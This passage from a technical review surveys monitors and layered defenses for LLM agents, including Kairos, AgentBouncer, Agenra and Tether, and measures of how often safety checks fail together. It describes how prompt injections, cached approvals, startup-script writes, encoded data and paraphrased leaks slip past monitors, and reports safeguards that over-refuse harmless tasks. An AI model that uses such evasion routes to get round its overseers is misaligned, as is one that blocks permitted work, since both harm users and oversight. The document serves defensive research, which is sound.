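| Llama Guard on tool calls | 0% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 17.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |
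| AgentSentinel | 16.5% | 50.6% | 25.9% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.9% | 7.1% | 15.3% | 7.1% | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The gap is clearest with Drift, which stopped about two thirds of the injected commands but none of the attacks by the other three routes. On the planted-script route, Drift included running the script in its plan.

Two other defenses that inspect only tool calls had some low attack success rates, but mainly because they blocked ordinary work. AgentSpec stopped every planted script because one of its rules blocks any call to Python, which also caused about 26 percent of harmless tool calls to fail. Llama Guard blocked 72 percent of harmless tool calls, so the agent often never reached the attack and almost never finished its task.

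The averages are also misleading if the attacker can choose the route. AgentSpec lets through fewer attacks on average than AgentSentinel, but its worst route lets through 89 percent, compared with 51 percent for AgentSentinel. AgentBouncer's worst route lets through 15.3 percent, which is much lower but still far above the 0.25 percent that the budget example assumed for a single gate.

AgentSentinel also monitors activity inside tool executions, but it reacts only after an event has occurred, so it can't prevent harm that takes a single system call. In 24 attacks, the full damage was done by the time it killed the process, and 37 more attacks had a partial effect.

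Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of steps that did not look harmful alone, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Five involved writing malicious code to a file that the shell runs at startup. The arbiter received the file's name but not the text the script was adding. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent and a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who could study AgentBouncer and try again might do better.

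A version without the arbiter refused everything outside the list of 60 permissions. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2 percent of its tasks. Both versions check the same system calls, so the difference comes from the arbiter's judgment, which lets the agent complete more tasks but also lets some attacks through.

### Release, refuse or defer

Any such judge may have to decide before the evidence exists. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, give the example of an agent that follows an online guide while setting up a code repository. The guide tells it to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a set of changes. Honest guides give the same advice, so refusing every hook would break legitimate work. The attack becomes visible only when the hook runs and tries to send a private key to a stranger.

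The Kairos system can wait. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and places a monitor outside it, on the channels through which the agent changes the user's files or reaches the network. The monitor makes one of three decisions about each outgoing action.

- **Refuse**, if one of the operator's rules forbids the action.
- **Release**, if the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source, and the operator has cleared the destination to receive the data.
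- **Defer**, in all other cases.

The agent can usually continue while an action is on hold. Kairos applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent sees. It holds back a deferred message and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, such as when it fetches a web page, the decision can't be deferred.

A separate language model, called the decision oracle, later releases or refuses each deferred action. It receives the user's task, the origin of each value and a record of what the agent has done since the deferral. A person could take its place. The oracle can't overturn a refusal by the policy, so its mistakes affect only deferred actions.

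This rule could help on the office's report path. If the owner's request contains the delivery partner's address, and the policy allows the partner to receive the client list, Kairos releases the message. If the address comes from a page that the subagent found, Kairos defers the message. The forged address would then at least attract attention, which it would not if the policy only allowed the assistant to send messages.

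Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office-style tasks and 629 cases of indirect prompt injection. The table gives the results with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Progent, one of the comparison systems, limits tool calls with a policy that a model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content.

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
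|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |
| Kairos, with refusal instead of deferral | No measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |

Refusing every doubtful action halved the number of completed tasks without making the agent measurably safer. The policy therefore provided the security in this test, and deferring doubtful actions to the oracle recovered the lost work. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83 percent of actions without consulting the oracle, and the oracle wrongly refused only one. Each configuration ran once, so the defended agent's small lead over the undefended agent in tasks completed without an attack may be due to chance.

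However, AgentDojo's tools are simulated, with no real files or network connections to check, so it does not test whether Kairos catches scripts. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor, including the tool's name and arguments. In real use, Kairos would see only file paths, network addresses and data, and would have to defer some actions that a rule about tools could settle. The 2.7 percent result is good evidence about the decision rule, but Joos and Pradel provide better evidence for the boundary because their attacks ran as real processes.

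An attacker who rewrote each injection over six rounds succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 52.4 percent against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. The office owner who writes "send the list to our delivery partner" allows a similar attack if the agent has to get the partner's address from the web. Hempel and colleagues regard 8.8 percent as a minimum because their attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked.

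Deferral also reduced task completion more in longer tasks. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced attack success from 37.8 to 1.7 percent, but the agent completed 37.1 percent of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5 percent without a defense. Later steps often depended on an action that was still on hold.

Hempel and colleagues distinguish confinement, which ensures that every action reaches the monitor, from authorization, which decides what to release. They guarantee confinement even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the monitored channels are the only way out, the host computer and the monitor work correctly, and the model provider does not collude with the attacker. The last assumption is necessary because Kairos lets traffic to the model provider through. Under Anderson's rule, this makes the provider part of the security apparatus.

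Authorization also assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise data. Kairos detects sensitive data by matching text, so it would miss an encoded client list and could release it to an approved destination. It would still defer a message to an unknown destination.

### Old approvals for new requests

AgentBouncer needs shortcuts to be usable. A typical bug fix involves about 28,000 decisions on system calls and network requests. Asking the arbiter about every one would take more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task. The list of permissions settles 97 percent of these decisions, and AgentBouncer answers most of the rest from a cache of the arbiter's earlier decisions. The arbiter decides only about eight requests per task, and each of its decisions is reused roughly 118 times. With these shortcuts, AgentBouncer adds 47 seconds and less than half a cent to a task.

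Some cached approvals cover only repeats of the same request, but the arbiter can extend an approval to a whole folder if it classifies everything inside as equally safe. In one test, a harmless command needed to read a file about the computer's processors. The arbiter allowed this and extended the approval to the system folder above it. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting in another part of that folder, and the cache allowed it without a new check by the arbiter.

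The request did reach AgentBouncer, so in a narrow sense the system still invoked its monitor every time. But AgentBouncer applied a decision made about a different file. This gives the attacker a shortcut, since other requests for sensitive files have to pass the arbiter.

The cache accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks. In the kernel setting, it probably made no difference, because the arbiter allowed the same access on other routes. However, Joos and Pradel's attacks were not designed to exploit the cache. They acknowledge that an attacker could overwrite a script after the arbiter has approved running it. The new version would start without a new judgment, although the arbiter would still have to judge any new file or connection it needed.

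A check may need to give different answers to identical requests. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and uploads it again with the same command. A cache that stored decisions by command alone would allow both uploads. Their system, Tether, gives each file a sensitivity label that follows its contents when a program copies them, so it allows the first upload and blocks the second.

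A cached approval is therefore safe only while everything the decision depended on stays the same. Kairos avoids the problem by releasing one action at a time, but it has to defer the next action that uses the same untrusted value. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is even stricter. Each approval covers a single call with particular stored values, and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs, even if the tool then fails. If the agent produces an identical message again, it needs a new approval.

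The office could reasonably cache permission to read ordinary program files for the length of a task, but single-use approvals would be worth the interruption for messages that contain the client list.

### A reviewer that approves everything

Many pipelines rely on a reviewing agent to stop harmful actions before another agent carries them out. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker controls the reviewer. Their pipeline had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviewed each task, and an executor that could change a database of email records. Of its 60 tasks, 24 were unsafe.

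The main attack replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. When the executor had to check each action itself, it carried out none of them in three runs, even though the validator still approved them all.

The executor checked a signed token and a policy. The token was a piece of data proving that someone with the secret signing key had approved this task. The policy stated which actions the system allowed on which data, and the executor consulted it directly rather than relying on the validator's assessment.

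Safin and colleagues also tested the two parts separately, against an attacker who had the signing key. Every unsafe action went through when only the token was used, because the attacker could sign forged approvals, and none went through when only the policy was used. A signature shows who approved an action, but not whether the action should be allowed. Tokens may still stop attackers who lack the key, but this experiment did not test that.

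The experiment confirms that the enforcement works, but not that a company could write an equally accurate policy for its own office. In the main runs, the policy was a copy of the labels that Safin and colleagues used to score the tasks. They repeated the test with a handwritten policy that did not use the labels, but the same team wrote it, and it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks. If a policy forbids all 24 unsafe tasks and the executor obeys it, no unsafe action can occur. The attack also did not have to fool a model, since the compromised validator was built to approve everything. The experiment used only one pipeline and one fairly small model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, and the separate test of token and policy ran only once.

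Another attack tested the validator's actual judgment. The researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the validator read a summary of it. The validator became so strict that it approved no unsafe tasks, but it also blocked 49 percent of the legitimate ones. The executor's check could not restore those legitimate tasks, because it can only stop actions that the validator has approved.

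Safin and colleagues then added an observer, a further model call that removed the forged claim before the validator saw it. This cut the share of legitimate tasks that were blocked to 7 percent. The validator also approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, or three out of 72 trials, and the executor's policy stopped all three. These cases are few, but they are better evidence for the check than the main attack is, because in them a working model made a real mistake.

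### What full coverage leaves open

A monitor that covers every path still enforces only the policy it has. Shivakumar and colleagues show this clearly with Agenra, a system that checks tool calls against permissions that can run out, such as permission to send one message. They proved properties of the monitor's core in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs, and listed the proofs' assumptions.

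In the paper's main example, an agent should send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. The original policy allowed the agent to send her any public content, including public text from an attacker. A revised policy also required the message to come from the tool that extracts the public parts. An attacker's text could still pass if the agent ran it through that tool first, so the policy needed another rule about what went into the tool. The monitor can enforce each version correctly, but it can't detect a missing rule.

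Changing a policy is also risky, because widening a permission can block legitimate work. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission on its list that fits, starting with the one for B. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which the old policy prevented.

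Agenra also relies on others to be honest and accurate:

- **Tools** must do only what their descriptions declare. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a tool with fewer effects than it really had, the monitor let an undeclared deletion through.
- **Trusted sources** must be right. If an attacker controls the address directory, the monitor will correctly enforce the wrong address.
- **Reviewers** must judge well. The monitor checks that an approval exists, not that it was sensible.

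A check at the system boundary could catch the undeclared deletion, so it would complement Agenra's more detailed rules about tools. It would not correct a false entry in a trusted directory.

A check on actions also does not protect the user from a false answer. Hempel and colleagues explicitly exclude harm caused by the agent's response text. If the office owner asks the assistant for the delivery partner's address, receives the forged one and sends the client list to it from a phone, no harmful action passes through the monitor. The delegated errors that Wang and Mannby measured were wrong answers of this kind, so a check on actions would not have stopped them.

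Harmful content can also hide in a permitted action. An agent with permission to edit a program can add a security flaw to it, and the system calls will look the same as for a legitimate edit. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope on two coding benchmarks, with a false alarm rate of 4.7 percent. But that scope excluded attacks recognizable only by reading the content, as well as work involving databases and background processes. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28 percent of recorded runs on one benchmark and 22 percent on the other require a judgment about content. They also refined their policy on traces from the benchmarks, so the perfect score may not carry over to new tasks.

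The monitor can also fail, and if every path depends on it, the whole defense fails with it. Early versions of Tether overlooked some ways of reaching a file, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. A test attacker succeeded 40 percent of the time until repairs cut the rate to zero. Anderson had warned that a system's security is still unknown after a team of testers fails to break in. This is why the panel wanted a monitor small enough to analyze completely.

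The parts of Agenra and Tether that their developers verified in Lean move in that direction, although both systems also depend on larger, unverified software. The language models that make the difficult decisions in Kairos and AgentBouncer are far from meeting Anderson's third requirement. Hempel and colleagues limit the consequences by letting the operator forbid some actions, whatever the oracle decides. AgentBouncer's operators can do the same, but its default list contains only permissions, so by default no second check stops a harmful system call that the arbiter wrongly allows.

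## Do layers of defense fail independently?

An operator could put a second check behind AgentBouncer's arbiter, but how much it helps depends on whether the two checks miss the same attacks. In 2026 experiments, some pairs of checks overlapped very little, while others did hardly better together than the better check did alone.

### The case for layers

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, Jaap-Henk Hoepman rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, arguing that nobody who designs a secure system properly builds it as a chain. A house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks on every door and window, so a burglar who breaks the worst lock still has to get past the alarm. Similarly, a company runs monitoring software behind its firewall, and antivirus programs on each computer. Hoepman suggests picturing security as a wall that an attacker shoots at. One hole is sometimes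 big enough to crawl through, but the attacker usually needs several.

The burglar will still choose the worst lock, but the alarm covers every door. If we measure a defense's strength as the negative logarithm of its miss rate, the house's strength is that of its worst lock plus that of the alarm, provided the two fail independently. If the locks and the alarm share a power supply, a burglar who cuts the power defeats both.

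Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the benefit of layering defenses depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If ten safety techniques each fail 10 percent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, that chance is 10 percent, the same as with a single technique.

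*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out, in a discussion of safety barriers, that even a small overlap in what the layers miss matters when the layers are good. If two checks each miss 1 percent of attacks and fail independently, 0.01 percent of attacks get past both. If one attack in 1,000 also gets past both for a shared reason, the joint miss rate is about 0.11 percent, or eleven times as high.

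Security advice seldom includes such figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layered defenses without quantifying the value of each layer.

### Rules and model judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) measured the value of layering checks that read an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. Of the 1,119 labeled actions in the test, 560 were harmful enough to block, 379 were harmless, and 180 deserved only a warning. Yang left the 180 out of the error rates.

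One check was a set of 174 rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. An older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5.

The rules missed 13.4 percent of the 560 harmful actions and Opus missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 8 actions (1.4 percent), and they both missed 7. Haiku also missed 10.5 percent. If its misses were independent of Opus's, they would both miss about 6 actions (1.1 percent), but they both missed 29.

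| Pair | Missed by the better layer alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both | Equivalent layers | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 59 | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Haiku | 59 | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.12 |

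The pairs that include the rules behave as the total-effort rule predicts. The pairs of judges are closer to best shot, in which protection depends only on the better layer. Opus and Sonnet together missed 49 of the 59 actions that Opus missed on its own.

### How many layers is a pair worth?

The last two columns of the table give Yang's "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers of average quality that would together miss as much as the combined real layers do.

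If n independent layers each miss a share g of attacks, all of them miss gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

n = ln P / ln g

Yang sets g to the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Two independent layers then score exactly 2, because their joint miss rate is p₁ · p₂, which equals g².

n is a pair's joint strength divided by the average strength of its two layers. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119 and P is 7/560 = 0.0125, so n = 4.38 / 2.13 = 2.06. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 29/560 = 0.052, so n = 2.96 / 2.25 = 1.32.

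The measure has a lower bound because two layers can never both miss more than the better one misses alone. P is therefore at most the smaller miss rate, and

n ≥ ln(smallest miss rate) / ln g

This is the score a pair would get under best shot. It is 1 if the two layers are equally good and higher if they differ, because the better layer is then stronger than the average. For the rules and Opus, it is 2.25 / 2.13 = 1.06.

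A score is hard to interpret without this bound. Yang also tried a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7 percent of the harmful actions. Paired with the judges, it scored between 1.91 and 1.97. That looks like near-perfect independence, but the scores had to be high because the lower bounds for those pairs were 1.83 to 1.88.

Seven joint misses are also too few to prove that the rules and Opus are independent. The 95 percent interval for their score runs from 1.72 to 2.48. A test that Yang planned before collecting the new verdicts did not establish independence for any pair that included the rules.

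The rules also had an advantage, because Yang's project had tuned or repaired them using two collections that supplied 473 of the 560 harmful actions. They missed 52.9 percent of the other 87, which mostly involved cloud services and similar systems that the rules were not written for. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of another layer, it lets through about half of what the other misses.

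Every layer missed most of the dangerous shell commands that another team had collected. Pairs that included the rules scored only about midway between best shot and total effort, but still higher than pairs of judges.

### Judges from different companies

Yang added a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections to test whether judges from different companies overlap less. The model scored between 1.26 and 1.34 when paired with the other judges, about the same as two Claude models together, and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

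*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary failures, with no attacker involved. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, one agent handed work to another. When both ran on the same Mistral model, both failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did. Some of this overlap could come from the first agent passing on bad results. But giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures, so sharing a model was at least part of the cause. Choosing the different model from another company made no further measurable difference.

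More judges do not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that k judges are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 2.18. As more judges with the same correlation join, the number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, and never exceeds it.

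Kohli's two votes can't be compared with Yang's layers, because Kohli's judges decide by majority, while any one layer in a stack can block an action. Both results are still evidence against adding more chat models for protection. The agent is usually a chat model too, and *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that model-based checkers often fail for the same reasons as the models they check.

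### Hard cases

Two judges that share no particular flaw can still fail together because some harmful actions are hard for both to recognize. Suppose one harmful action in ten is hard, and each judge misses 60 percent of the hard ones and 5 percent of the rest. Each judge then misses 10.5 percent overall, like Haiku and Opus. Even if their errors on any given action are independent, 36 percent of the hard actions and 0.25 percent of the rest get past both judges, which is 3.8 percent of all harmful actions. Multiplying their overall miss rates would predict 1.1 percent.

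Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that the same thing can happen with computer programs written independently to do the same job. Yang tried to estimate how much of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty, using the errors of other layers to identify the hard cases. The estimates ranged from 31.8 to 61.8 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers Yang used and what counted as a miss, so the share due to difficulty remains uncertain.

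Difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall in accuracy for Kohli's judges, or up to 13.5 percent with a finer breakdown. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each question. A question that is easy for people may be hard for every model, so the two results could both be right.

The remedy is similar whether judges make errors on the same actions because the actions are difficult or because the judges share a flaw. A third judge will probably make errors on them too, so the operator needs a check that can classify them easily. A pattern rule can work because it matches the name of a forbidden file, however innocent the rest of the command looks.

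### Accuracy is a poor guide to what a layer adds

A second layer only matters for the attacks that get past the first. Haiku misses 10.5 percent of all harmful actions but 49 percent of those that Opus misses. The rules are slightly less accurate than Haiku overall, but they miss only 12 percent of what Opus misses, so they are the better second layer for Opus.

Yang made the same comparison for larger stacks. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted the actions that all three missed but a further check would catch. The totals below sum all four groups, so one action can count several times.

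| Added check | Miss rate alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth judge (average) | 13.3% | 22 |
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules plus a set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The 50-pattern list | 85.7% | 9 |

The additional cloud rules cut the miss rate by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The 50-pattern list was by far the least accurate check, but it caught a few actions that the judges missed. An operator therefore has to test a new layer on the attacks that the existing layers miss. This takes more work than reading a published accuracy figure, and if the existing layers are good, there may be few such attacks to test on.

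### Referrals to a person

Yang's judges could also refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If referrals count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent and was by far the most accurate judge. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8 percent, close to Opus's rate.

Whether referrals count as catches or misses changed five of Yang's conclusions, and counting them as catches favored GPT-5.5 each time. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges seemed to stop 21 more harmful actions, but 8 of these were referrals. The contrast between rules and judges holds either way. With referrals counted as misses, the rules and Opus still missed 7 of the same actions, while Haiku and Opus missed 35 of the same actions.

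The right count depends on how the recipient handles referrals, and Yang had no data on that. In the office assistant, referrals go to the owner, so their value depends on the owner's judgment.

### Three unlike layers in a chatbot

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for total effort. The chatbot in the paper looks up documents before it answers. One layer of defense screens the user's message. Another marks where each piece of text came from and tells the model not to follow instructions found in documents. The last checks the answer before the user sees it.

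Without any defense, 71.4 percent of attacks succeeded. The screen alone reduced this to 44.2 percent, the source marks to 51.8 percent and the answer check to 38.6 percent. We can predict the result for a combination by multiplying the fractions that each layer lets through. The answer check, for example, lets through 38.6/71.4, or 54 percent, of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| Layers | Best layer alone | Predicted if independent | Observed |
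|---|---|---|---|
| Screen and source marks | 44.2% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Screen and answer check | 38.6% | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Source marks and answer check | 38.6% | 28.0% | 22.4% |
| All three | 38.6% | 17.3% | 11.3% |

The results are close to or better than the prediction for independent layers, and well below what best shot would give. This makes sense because the layers examine different things at different points. The combined effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, not larger as Ahmed and colleagues say. The three separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points, while the full system achieved a reduction of 60.1.

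The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the test contained only 284 attacks. Many attacks in the collection were paraphrases of others, so the screen may have trained on near copies of those in the test. The paper's listed sources account for only 2,240 of its 2,840 attacks. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all now old. An attacker who hides an instruction in a document faces only two of the three layers, because the screen reads only the user's message.

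### When the attacker adapts

Neither Yang nor Ahmed and colleagues let an attacker adapt to the defenses. Yang scored a fixed set of actions, but an attacker who knows the 174 rules could reword an action so that it matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. If Opus caught reworded actions as often as the originals, the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3 percent to 10.5 percent.

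Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used adaptive attackers to test seven safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to do what it would normally refuse. The test used 100 harmful requests and targeted Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training. One attack searched for combinations of ready-made sentences to put around a request. The other used a language model to rewrite its own prompts, with about a thirtieth as many tries.

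| Safeguard | Success of sentence search | Success of rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model that classifies prompts and answers | 3% | 19% |
| Majority vote over garbled copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Added instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Classifier on the model's middle layers | 73% | 21% |
| Classifier on the model's early layers | 75% | 21% |
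| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
| Filter for odd characters and words | 74% | 24% |

The guard model provided most of the protection against the sentence search, as expected under best-shot security. The attack succeeded 2.3 percent of the time with all seven safeguards and 3 percent with the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

But the best safeguard depended on the attack. The guard hardly helped against the rewriting model: 81 percent of attacks failed with it, compared with 78 percent with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81 percent in the guard's defense. The instructions that encourage refusal cut the rewriting model's success by two thirds, though they had not helped against the sentence search. An operator who had tested only the sentence search would have kept the guard and might have removed the instructions.

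### Three meanings of "diverse"

Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that people who call a set of safeguards diverse may have any of three questions in mind.

- **Same requests.** If the attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard, do the same harmful requests get through?
- **Same prompts.** If every safeguard sees the same prompt, do they miss the same ones?
- **Whole stack.** How often does an attacker succeed against all the safeguards working together?

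Excluding the guard model, the correlation between two safeguards' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond this difference between requests.

On 800 shared prompts, the failures of the filter for improbable text and the classifier on early layers had a correlation of 1. This result is misleading because neither defense blocked a single prompt, so they failed together every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in any such comparison, which makes it easy to spot defenses that block nothing.

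An operator can judge how safe the system is only from the answer to the third question. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as complete systems, and no pair did better than its stronger member. The six safeguards other than the guard did slightly better together than the best of them did alone, with attacks succeeding 57 percent of the time instead of 65 percent. On Llama 2, which has stronger safety training, the same six together did no better than the best of them alone.

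The six safeguards together also did worse than their separate tests had suggested. When the attacker took them on one at a time, only 47 percent of requests got past all six. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. An attack that succeeds 74 percent of the time does not succeed on the same requests in every run. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, only about 67 percent of requests would succeed in two runs, even with no safeguards. Three of the four pairs had predicted rates of 65 to 67 percent, so combining the results of separate tests can make a second layer appear to help when it does nothing.

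### Removing the output filter

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) removed one layer from a stack of defenses to see what it contributed. They put three secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's instructions and built an attacker that learned from each reply. The chatbot had a screen for incoming messages and several defenses that relied on the model, such as security rules in its instructions. It also had an output filter, a simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions.

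With all the defenses in place, none of 5,000 attacks produced a leak. Without the output filter, 23 did. With only the filter, there were also no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. The other layers therefore added no measurable protection to the filter, as in the best-shot model, where security depends only on the strongest defense.

Those other layers did help each other. Each leaked secrets within 2,770 attacks when used alone, but together, without the filter, they leaked no complete secret in 5,000 attacks. None of the 23 leaks scored above 0.10 for severity, which corresponds to the chatbot's name or a few phrases from its instructions; a leaked secret would have added 0.30. This looks more like total effort, although it rests on a single run.

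The filter's perfect record is less impressive than it seems. Deep and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells security testing, counted a leak only when a reply contained exact text from the instructions. The filter blocks replies on nearly the same grounds, so it could hardly have failed. If the attacker had persuaded the model to paraphrase its instructions or encode a secret, the filter would have let the reply through and the researchers would have counted no leak.

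## Can adding a layer make an agent system worse?

A layer that adds no measurable protection, like several in the chatbot experiment, can still block legitimate messages. Layers can also interfere with each other, and in one 2026 experiment an extra layer made an agent both less useful and easier to attack.

### One veto is enough

In most stacks, any single layer can block an action. A harmful action gets through only if every layer misses it, while a legitimate action gets through only if every layer allows it. If n independent layers each have a false alarm rate of f, together they block a share

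1 − (1 − f)^n

of legitimate actions. For four layers at 5 percent each, this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. If each layer also misses 10 percent of attacks, only 0.01 percent of attacks get past all four.

Overlap between layers weakens their protection but keeps false alarms down. If four layers each block 5 percent of legitimate actions, together they would block 5 percent if they all blocked the same actions, and 20 percent if no two layers blocked the same one.

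False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because one task takes many actions. If the office assistant makes ten tool calls per task and all four layers check each call, 87 percent of tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per layer, 33 percent of tasks will.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured how a filter's errors accumulate in an agent with long-term memory and no attacker. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, and the filter checked each one, dropping 2.2 percent overall. If the drops had been independent, about 20 percent of questions would have lost at least one memory. The actual figure was 14.9 percent. An audit of 50 sampled drops found good grounds for only 2. The agent's accuracy still did not fall measurably, because it could answer most questions without the missing memory.

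An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring layers to agree. If two of the four layers must object before the system blocks an action, the false alarm rate falls from 18.5 to 1.4 percent, but the miss rate rises from 0.01 to 0.37 percent. Claude Code's auto mode makes a similar trade. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents the mode as a remedy for the inattention that constant approval requests cause. According to gu-log (2026), a site that summarized Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary tool calls. Adding a stage that rechecks those blocks cut this to 0.4 percent but made the system less safe, because the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 percent.

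### Seven safeguards and 100 harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured the false alarms of their seven jailbreak safeguards, using 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna-7B refused 8 of them with no safeguard and between 8 and 39 with a single safeguard. It refused 60 of the prompts in at least one of the single-safeguard tests. With the complete stack, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard.

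Alotaibi and Ahmed calculate that there would have been 81 refusals if the safeguards had acted independently, close to the observed 83. But their calculation counts the model's own 8 refusals again for every safeguard. Counting them once gives about 68, so the stack did considerably worse than it would have with independent false alarms. The added instructions and the garbled copies of the prompt both change how the model produces its answer, and together they provoke refusals that neither causes alone. The stack also refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in another set.

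### Thirteen defenses in 66 arrangements

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such interactions in agents. They implemented 13 published defenses against indirect prompt injection in the same agent. Nine change or filter the text the model reads, one restricts its tools, one checks proposed tool calls, and two clean the content that tools return. They chose five stacks of four defenses and formed every smaller stack that kept the same order, which gave 66 arrangements including the undefended agent. They tested each arrangement on 40 harmless tasks and 240 attacks from AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. Further tests brought the total to 26,222 runs.

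The table shows some of the results. Delimiters mark where outside text begins and ends, and the tool filter limits which tools the agent can use. Spotlighting adds a marker to outside text, PromptArmor neutralizes suspicious text, Task Shield checks tool calls against the user's task, and CommandSans deletes text that looks like a command. The last column compares how much text the models processed.

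| Defenses | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters | 11.2% | 92.5% | 1.29 |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 52.5% | 0.47 |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 0.60 |
| Delimiters, tool filter and CommandSans | 3.3% | 50.0% | 2.40 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor and Task Shield | 0.4% | 57.5% | 2.11 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, Task Shield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.14 |

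With delimiters and the tool filter together, the agent kept almost all of its usefulness, and only one of the 240 attacks succeeded. Adding CommandSans raised the number of successful attacks to eight and cut the number of completed tasks from 31 to 20.

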